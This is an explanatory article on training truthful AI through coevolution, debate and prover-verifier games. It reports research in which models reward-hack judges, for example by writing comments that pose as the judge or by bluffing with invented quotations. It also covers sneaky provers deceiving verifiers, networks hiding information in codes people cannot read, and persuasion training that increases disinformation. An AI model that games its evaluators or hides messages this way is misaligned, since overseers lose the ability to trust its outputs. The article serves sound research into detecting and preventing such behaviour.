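Each new checker catches 90% of the lies it learned from, so every round looks like a success to the developer, but the third checker is no better than the first. This is cycling, and here it results from forgetting. The second checker lost the ability to catch omissions because the model it trained against had stopped using them. Cartlidge and Bullock explain in *Caring versus Sharing* that coevolution rewards candidates only for beating their current opponents, so they can lose skills that worked against earlier ones.

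Cycles can also arise when winning is intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Watson and Pollack built simple number games to study this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. For example, suppose each player has two numbers, and a contest compares only the number on which the two players are closer. Let A be (2, 9), B be (6, 8) and C be (3, 6). A beats B by 9 to 8, B beats C by 8 to 6, and C beats A by 3 to 2. A population could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each new player beating the one before it, while the players' totals went from 9 to 14 to 11 and back to 9. A judge who compares answers in pairs could produce the same pattern by focusing on accuracy in one pair and tone in another.

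Disengagement happens when one side wins every contest. Everyone on the same side then has the same score, so selection can't favour any of them over the others. Cartlidge and Bullock showed this with two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long. The string with more 1s won each contest. To give one population, the parasites, an advantage, they had 75% of its mutations produce a 1, compared with 50% for the other population, the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites got so far ahead that the populations disengaged for about 250 generations. Both then drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts.

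GRPO has a similar weakness, since it learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. A checker that flags everything a model writes would therefore stop the model from improving. A checker that catches every lie would not stop it, as long as the model sometimes tells the truth and the checker lets those answers pass.

Coevolution can also settle into a mediocre stable state. Suppose a model gives only vague answers, and the checker learns to pass them. Because the checker isn't trained on specific claims, it often flags them wrongly, so selection keeps favoring vague answers. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites 1998 work by Ficici and Pollack on how hard it is to avoid both this kind of standstill and the collapse of one side.

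### Moderation, archives and wider tests

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy for disengagement is to reward parasites that sometimes lose. Let x be a parasite's win rate divided by the win rate of the best parasite in its generation. Its fitness is then:

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

A parasite's fitness is highest when x = λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one gets a fitness of 1, while the best one gets 0.89. In a typical run with this setting, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both reached a higher standard. Setting λ too low made them stagnate. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that moderation may also help with sorting networks, the problem Hillis studied.

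This remedy suits a program that chooses questions, because questions a model gets right only sometimes are the most useful for training. Applying it to verdicts would be a mistake, because it would reward a checker for letting some lies through.

The usual remedy for forgetting is an archive. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame" stores the best candidate from every generation and tests new candidates against a selection of old ones. In the example with omissions and denials, the developer would train each checker on both kinds of lie. But an archive contains only the opponents that one run produced. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that evolved robots with and without a hall of fame. The robots evolved with one were better at beating old opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to the robots evolved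 without one.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). Researchers can estimate global progress by testing against opponents from separate runs. The paper compares four methods on simulated robots, in which predators try to catch prey as quickly as possible. Three of the methods use archives. The fourth, Generalist, keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations it copies ten robots of each kind, trains the copies against ten strong opponents, and then tests them against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it does better on this wider test.

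All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so in every phase. When the researchers tested the best robots from ten runs of each method against one another, Generalist's predators averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its prey averaged 0.72, compared with 0.28 and 0.51 for the simplest archive method. The comparison did not include ordinary coevolution, so it doesn't show how much each method improves on it. Even so, one Generalist predator that was effective against most prey spun harmlessly in place when a particular opponent moved back and forth.

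A developer could apply the same principle to a truth checker by training it on some models' lies and keeping the new version only if it also does better on lies from models trained separately. A checker can still do well on average while failing in rare cases. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a proposal by Ficici and by Noble and Watson to treat each opponent or test in coevolution as a separate objective. A checker that catches an unusual lie missed by all the other checkers would then survive even if its average score was low.

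*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces many of these failures to the lack of a reference for evaluation that is stable but keeps improving. A growing archive of answers could serve as that reference for truth checkers, if reliable evidence determines which answers count as true.

### A task generator that favoured one agent

Coevolution can also fail because the program that sets the test benefits from one side's success. PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a program to generate tasks for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The researchers want a protagonist that can cope with many environments, so the generator should choose tasks that are difficult but possible. Nobody knows the best possible score on a new task, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead. The generator and the antagonist both receive a reward equal to the antagonist's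 score minus the protagonist's. If both agents score 0 on an impossible task, the generator's reward is 0. If the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 30, the generator's reward is 50.

Dharna and colleagues describe a trial of this on a robotics problem in which the generator could change a joint's resistance while an agent was moving. The generator applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, but training did not work. The researchers never fully established how the generator told the agents apart. The two may have begun to move through different positions, so the robot's current state revealed which agent was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognise.

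A truth checker could develop the same bias if it were rewarded for the gap between two models' scores. Hiding the models' names would not be enough, because the checker could recognise their writing styles. It would be safer to fix the questions before either model answers and to reward the checker only for verdicts that match known facts.

Networks that train together can also develop a code that people can't read. CycleGAN learns to turn aerial photographs into maps, and then to turn the maps back into photographs that match the originals. Another network, the discriminator, trains alongside it to distinguish generated maps from real ones. Dharna and colleagues recount that in 2017, Chu and colleagues found that the generated maps contained the photographs' missing details in a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the restored photograph,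 although that part of the map looked plain grey. The same could happen if a developer tests a model's summaries by having a second model reconstruct the original documents from them. If the two models train together, they could pass the test by writing and reading summaries in a code that people can't understand.

### Robots that signal to one another

The most direct evidence on how honesty evolves comes from experiments with the light-carrying robots mentioned earlier, which could use their signals to help or mislead one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots searching for food in a square arena, three metres on each side. The food and a source of poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every twentieth of a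 second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Using its blue light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signalled food risked losing its place.

Thirty genes set the connections in each robot's small neural network. The genes started out random, so the lights had no meaning at first. The researchers evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations, varying whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection picked the best individual robots or all the robots from the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose lights they had disabled.

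| Robots in a colony | Selection picks | Signals that evolved | Performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The best colonies | Useful | Better |
| Identical | The best individuals | Useful | Better |
| Unrelated | The best colonies | Useful | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Misleading | Worse |

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots still tended to approach blue light. This attraction probably evolved because the lights were informative at first. Robots gathered at the food while flashing at random, so the area around it was bluer than elsewhere, and robots that approached blue light found food faster. Once this response was common, a light in the wrong place could draw competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations but did not disappear.

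Useful signals did not always evolve into the best system. Among identical robots selected by colony, 12 runs evolved lights that marked the food and eight evolved lights that marked the poison. Marking the food scored higher on average (260 compared with 197), but no run switched systems in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined communication, so marking the poison was a local optimum. In the other two groups with useful signals, robots marked the poison much less consistently, and four runs switched to marking the food.

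A model and a checker that train together could settle on a poor convention in the same way. For example, the model might express doubt with a phrase that the checker recognizes as doubt but most readers overlook. Changing the phrase would lower the model's score until the checker had learned the new one.

### Hiding information instead of lying

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots that compete as individuals. They measured how well the blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (a perfectly predictable direction). The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, as robots gathered at the food with their lights flashing at random. It then fell sharply until about generation 46, because robots that kept their lights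 off near the food faced less competition. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

Even so, the lights never became completely uninformative. As they became less informative, other robots responded to them less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near the food, and selection against doing so weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

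The same feedback could affect a retrained checker. If the checker improves enough to make lying rare, the newest model will provide few lies for it to learn from, and it may get worse at detecting them. Continuing to train it on archived lies would reduce this risk. The robots' behaviour also resembles an omission more than a false statement, and a fact-checking program that scores only the claims in an answer would miss omissions.

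In further experiments, reported in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller varied how closely related the robots in a group were. They used five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 runs at each, and always selected the best individuals. Signals became more reliable as relatedness increased (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals found more food (a correlation of 0.84).

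How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to reliability. Groups that used their lights more tended to do worse when the robots were unrelated (correlation −0.49) and better when they were identical (0.88). Similarly, a model that volunteers more information is not necessarily more honest, and rewarding it for saying more could make things worse if it benefits from misleading people.

### Why signals can be reliable

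The simplest explanation for reliable signals is that the sender and receiver share an interest. A sender gains by telling the truth when it benefits from the receiver making a good decision. Selecting the best colonies gave even unrelated robots a shared interest, because a robot could reproduce only if its whole colony did well.

Kinship has a similar effect, since a robot that helps an identical copy helps its own genes to spread. Hamilton's rule, which Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested in simulated foraging robots, predicts that a helpful behaviour will spread when:

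rb − c > 0

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the other individual, and r is their relatedness. If signalling loses a robot 2 points and gains another robot 5, it should spread when r is above 0.4. The rule assumes that selection is weak and that costs and benefits add up, so it will not predict every case exactly. The general pattern also appears in bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that, in an evolution experiment, their signalling system partly broke down when relatedness was lower.

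The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that handicaps can keep signals honest between strangers. In the simplest version of the theory, signalling has to handicap liars more than honest senders. Suppose convincing a receiver is worth 5 points. If honest senders lose 2 points by signalling and liars lose 6, honest senders come out 3 ahead and liars 1 behind. If everyone loses 2 points, both come out 3 ahead, so liars have as much reason to signal as honest senders. Mitri and colleagues deducted a flat 0.04 points for every moment that a robot's light was on, and the links between relatedness, reliability and performance stayed much the same. Likewise, penalizing a model for every claim would discourage true and false claims alike, whereas penalizing claims that turn out to be false affects liars more. This works only if someone can establish which claims are false.

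These theories concern whether a signal benefits the sender, so they apply to truthfulness only if true answers earn the reward. In the robot experiments, accurate signals were rewarded because the robots' scores came from time spent at real food. If a colony had instead earned points whenever a robot approached a blue light, lights in any position would have earned points, and even perfect cooperation would not have made them informative. Training a model on people's approval is closer to this second arrangement. A developer could give the model and its users a better shared interest by having the users complete a task with a known result using the model's answers, and rewarding the model for how well the users do.

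A model's copies may also share its interests without sharing the user's. If a copy serves as the judge and both earn a reward whenever the judge approves, the theory predicts that they will cooperate, but not that their answers will be true.

### What has to stay outside the contest

Retraining can keep a checker accurate as a model's answers change, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts. Their survey cites a study by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly updating a reward model reduced overoptimisation only with certain choices of update method and carried-over data. It also covers URPO, a method in which one model both answers questions and judges the answers. URPO often failed to produce a reliable judge when it used only the model's own rewards, and it needed human preference data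 as well.

A checker cannot supply its own training labels. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them lies, and the checker catches 240 of the lies with no false alarms. If the developer trains the next checker on these verdicts, the 60 missed lies count as examples of truth and make up about 8% of the 760 answers that passed. Training the model on the same 760 answers then teaches it the kinds of lie that the new checker has learned to accept. Repeating the process adds data but no information about which of the answers that passed were false.

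Adversarial training helps only in part. The survey describes APO, which trains a reward model and a language model against each other without needing new human labels at every step. This can expose weaknesses that a fixed reward model would keep. But the reward model still has to distinguish bad answers from good ones, and if it learns to reject whatever the language model currently writes, it will eventually reject true answers too. Debate and prover-verifier games, in which models argue for answers or try to convince a checker, also need an outside way to establish which answer is right.

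A developer can safely let the questions, the opponents and the checker's weights change from round to round, but the evidence that settles whether an answer is true has to come from a source that neither the model nor the checker can influence. People can add to that evidence or correct it when they learn more about the facts, but not because one side has started to lose.

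## Does self-play for honesty reward truth or persuasion?

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is true may judge it more accurately after hearing someone attack it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate, in which two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge, who may know less than either of them, picks which one earns the reward. Debate is a form of self-play because the debaters are usually copies of one model. The judge has no reason to trust either debater, but each gains by pointing out the other's errors, and an error is often easier to confirm than to find.

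Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no other model argues against it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant convinces the judge with probability c when its answer is right and w when its answer is wrong, the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. If the consultant always convinces the judge, the judge's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Consultancy is a pessimistic version of ordinary training on human approval, since nobody tells a real assistant to argue for wrong answers.

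### The assumption behind debate

Debate depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true answers and 90% of false ones, because the false ones sound better. A model trained on the judge's approval will learn to give false answers. Now add a critic that talks the judge out of a share e of the false answers and a share f of the true ones. True answers earn more only if:

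0.8(1 − f) > 0.9(1 − e)

If the critic defeats half of the false answers and a fifth of the true ones, true answers are approved 64% of the time and false ones 45%. If it defeats half of each, true answers are approved 40% of the time and false ones 45%, so false answers again do better. The critic is rewarded for winning, so it has as much incentive to attack a true answer as a false one. Debate favours truth only if attacks on false answers succeed sufficiently more often than attacks on true ones.

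### Judging stories without reading them

The best-known evidence for debate comes from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models a science-fiction story and a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The judges saw the question but not the story. Debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and a second program kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

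| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied persuasiveness by using different models and different amounts of selection among drafts. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In the formula for consultancy, selection raised w more than c. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

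They measured the advantage of being right with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater rated D points above its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 76% win rate for the correct side means an advantage of about 200 points. This advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, as the assumption behind debate requires.

That study did not change any model's weights. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of task. The model debated copies of itself, and a version of DPO made arguments more likely if they raised the judge's confidence in the debater's side. The reward did not use the correct answers. During training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy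 rose by 4 percentage points. The team also trained a consultant, which went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to 50% during training, but the judge became no more accurate.

Over the course of training, debaters increased the number of words they quoted from the story by 96%, while consultants reduced theirs by 70%, though that decline was barely significant. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

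Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues tested two arrangements between consultancy and debate, using consultants that never saw each other's arguments:

| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

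Hearing the case for both answers accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. Single-round debates, which left no chance to reply, were also as accurate as two-round debates. The judge may have done better mainly because the story contained stronger quotations for the right answer, rather than because debaters exposed each other's lies.

Both studies relied on quotations that a program could verify. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

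### Judges who have only the arguments

Later experiments removed the hidden text and tested whether judges could follow arguments about the world. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, their accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

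Random guessing would score 50%, so the people who heard debates were still wrong very often. The researchers also asked some of them about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but its own statistical test gives no evidence of a real difference (p = 1.0).

Language models gained less reliably from debate. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar models discussed their judgments, models in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, those in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer.

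*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It tested five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score for sorting correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A critic that is more fluent than the judge but no better at spotting errors would not help.

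### Arguing for what a model believes

These experiments measured whether the correct side won rather than whether the honest side did. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested honesty more directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each question from both sides.

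All four models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they had said they believed, which supports the idea that honesty has an advantage in debate. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge that rewarded those qualities would favour the dishonest side.

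The persuasive advantage could also have come from the judge's beliefs. The judge picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of who was debating. If it shared the debaters' opinions, a debater would have won more easily when defending its own opinion. The researchers could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to argue. When they described a judge who disagreed with a model's belief, the model often switched to the judge's side. In debates where the models took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second. A model trained by self-play could therefore learn to win by agreeing with the judge or exploiting the advantage of speaking second, without becoming more honest.

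### Training a model and its critic together

The accuracy of a judge shows how well debate works as a truth checker. It does not show that the debaters become truthful, since half of them argue for the wrong answer on instruction. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether training with a critic makes a model's own answers more accurate. Their team at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning on competition-style maths problems. Each round of training worked like this:

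1. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved a problem.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acted as a critic and wrote a short attack on the solution.
3. A smaller model, whose weights never changed, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

In a simpler version, the judge saw the solution without a critique. A third version replaced the judge with the correct answers to show how well the model could do with a perfect checker.

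| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the perfect checker. That gain was only two points, but the runs differed much more after their peaks. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic, but fell with the judge alone even as the reward kept rising. This matters to a developer who has no correct answers and so can't tell when to stop.

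The solver trained with the judge alone learned blatant exploits, such as writing comments into its solutions that pretended to come from the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not learn these exploits, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

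### How the critic went wrong

In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it, and they acknowledge that the limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors.

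Even with the limit, the critic's behaviour depended on how good the judge was. With the normal judge, the critic found real gaps in solutions but also quibbled about the wording of problems. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims, so f in the earlier inequality had risen.

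Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weak judge more reliable, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with no reply. But the solver's replies were not good examples of honest argument, because they relied on capital letters and accusations. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for defeating them, so it learned to quibble in the same way as a critic told to attack.

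The reward also trained the solver to ignore a prompt that told it to give wrong answers. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of normal runs. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about dishonest models, since a model can learn to ignore a prompt much more easily than it can unlearn a habit from training.

The team matched solvers and critics from different stages of training to look for cycling, a common problem in coevolution. Both improved early and then levelled off, with no clear cycles. Training against a fixed critic worked no better than training with no critic.

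In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this study used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. Neither study shows what would happen on questions without a definite answer, where a judge would find it harder to tell a good argument from one that is only persuasive.

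### Provers and verifiers

A prover-verifier game trains the judge as well. The prover tries to convince the verifier that the answer to a question is "yes", whether or not it is, and the verifier tries to be right. The prover can be much more capable than the verifier, just as someone who finds the solution to a hard puzzle can be more capable than someone who checks it. The aim is a method of checking with two properties:

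- Complete: if the answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier.
- Sound: if the answer is "no", no prover can.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, and half the questions have the answer "yes". The prover's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages let the verifier give 99% probability to every right answer, the prover's average penalty is (−ln 0.99 − ln 0.01)/2, or about 2.3. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the penalty falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages.

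If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as "accept only a proof that I can check", and the prover's best response is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier moves first and the questions come later, every equilibrium (a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy) is complete and sound. If both commit at the same time, a good method is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can in theory choose the rule "always give this answer" without checking anything.

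The researchers tried the game on a toy task, in which a verifier that could see only part of an image had to decide whether the image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The prover learned to send the sign's location, and the verifier learned to look there. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost all false claims, while a verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them.

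### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models solving primary-school maths problems. One model played two provers, with a prompt that told it which role to take. The helpful prover had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover had to write an incorrect one that did. The verifier was a much smaller model, in the main experiment about a thousandth of the prover's size in training compute. Each round had two stages:

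1. The researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers and a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the provers against that verifier with reinforcement learning. A convincing solution earned a reward if it suited the prover's role and a penalty if it did not.

The next verifier then trained on a mixture that included the provers' new solutions. This mixture works like the archives that coevolution researchers use to prevent forgetting. Training the verifier first matches the order of moves in the theory.

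Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find solutions that fooled the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, although no person had taken part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, according to a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The same weights produced both kinds of solution, so the training that made correct answers easier to check also made the model better at deceiving people when it was told to.

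A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, perhaps because it could not follow the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes.

### The cost in accuracy

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew long and hard to follow, and people became slower and less accurate at checking them. The researchers call the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 80% for the prover trained only on correctness and 60% for the helpful one.

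Kim and Lee tried to avoid the drawback by dividing the work. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the faithful translator, rewrote the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check, keeping the same final answers. A sneaky translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. It received the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

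Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier moves first. It states that a verifier and a faithful translator are part of an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator's answer always matches the solver's.
- The verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever the answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every possible solution whose answer is wrong.

In the proof, a perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier that moves first and chooses the best strategy must also make none. It therefore gives no credit to wrong solutions, because otherwise the sneaky translator would submit one that earned credit and cause an error. A translator that changed the solver's answer would earn more by keeping it.

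The theorem assumes that each translator can write any solution and always finds its best response. It also assumes that doing the assigned job always gets a higher reward than failing at it, however convincing the failure. The strongest assumption is that a perfect verifier is available, because the translator's help would add little to a verifier that good. Small verifiers and ordinary training satisfy these conditions only approximately, if at all.

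In the experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation, while Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, since the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The experiment also used small, old models, and nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translator reports the solver's answers almost unchanged, but about 43% of those answers were wrong, and the verifier still has to catch them.

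### Competing for an audience

Models can also compete without a critic or a proof. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the two based on the messages alone, and El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. The model had instructions to be truthful, but nobody replied to a message or compared it with the facts.

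In the headline results, 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and engagement figures are the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat a 50% win rate against the original. The deception and disinformation figures are relative increases, often from a low base. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures also come from different training methods. The table uses one method throughout, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A GPT-4o classifier counted the messages with false content.

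| Task and model | Win rate against original model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

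False content increased in five of the six cases, but it probably explains only a small part of the models' success. Qwen's false social media posts rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if those extra false posts always won, instead of winning half the time, they would add only 1.6 points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and were less often false. So selection for approval doesn't always increase falsehood, but nothing in this arrangement discourages it.

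The models' gains extended to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

### Opponents, evidence and labels

The experiments differ in many ways, so comparing their results can only suggest which features matter. The clearest evidence that an opponent helps comes from Kenton and colleagues, who used the same model, judge and problems with and without a critic. The opponent has to be able to attack the answer. In El and Zou's experiments, messages had rivals, but a rival message could compete only by offering something more attractive. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, and the model exploited the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, however, seeing both sides provided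 most of the benefit, perhaps because each side could quote the story.

A judge can settle a dispute by checking evidence. A debater who misquotes a story can be caught, and a reader can check a step in a calculation, but El and Zou's audience could not find out whether a watch case was silicone. But checkable evidence was not enough without an opponent. Khan and colleagues' consultants had the same quotation tool as the debaters, yet they could leave out whatever hurt their case, and the judge became less accurate as the consultants improved. The bluffing critic showed that an opponent was not enough either when the judge failed to check.

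In the prover-verifier games, known correct answers from outside the game determined both what the verifier learned and which solutions suited each prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues also tested a version in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used the known answers to train a better verifier. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and some withstood 8,000 steps of prover training, but people did not find the solutions any easier to judge.

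Debate is attractive because it doesn't require labels during training, and neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues used labels in the debaters' rewards. Both teams still needed correct answers to check whether debate had worked. Win rates could not have shown this, because Arnesen and colleagues' consultants also became more convincing without making their judge more accurate.

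## How do engineers keep a cheap score tied to the costly truth?

Debate and prover-verifier games still need some correct answers, and each one takes someone time to establish. Engineers who evolve physical designs have a similar problem, because they can measure how well a design really works but don't have time to do so for every candidate. A single three-dimensional simulation of airflow could take more than ten hours on a high-performance computer, as Jin notes in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005). At ten hours each, 1,200 evaluations, a small number for an evolutionary algorithm, would take 500 days. Engineers therefore select mostly by a score that is quick to compute and use the slow measurement sparingly.

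### Re-scoring the most promising candidates

A surrogate is a fast model, such as a small neural network, that predicts a candidate's fitness from examples engineers have already measured. Its main danger is a false optimum, a candidate that scores best on the surrogate but not on the real measure. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that evolution settles on the wrong solution when the surrogate has false optima. A surrogate can have them even if it fits its training examples very well, and Jin considers them more harmful than lower accuracy. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) reports that the problem is worse when candidates can vary in many ways. Written answers can vary in more ways than most engineering designs.

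Engineers usually re-score some candidates with the real measure and retrain the surrogate on the results. In a comparison that Jin cites, re-scoring the candidates that the surrogate ranked highest worked best. These candidates are the most likely to become parents, and a false optimum will be among them.

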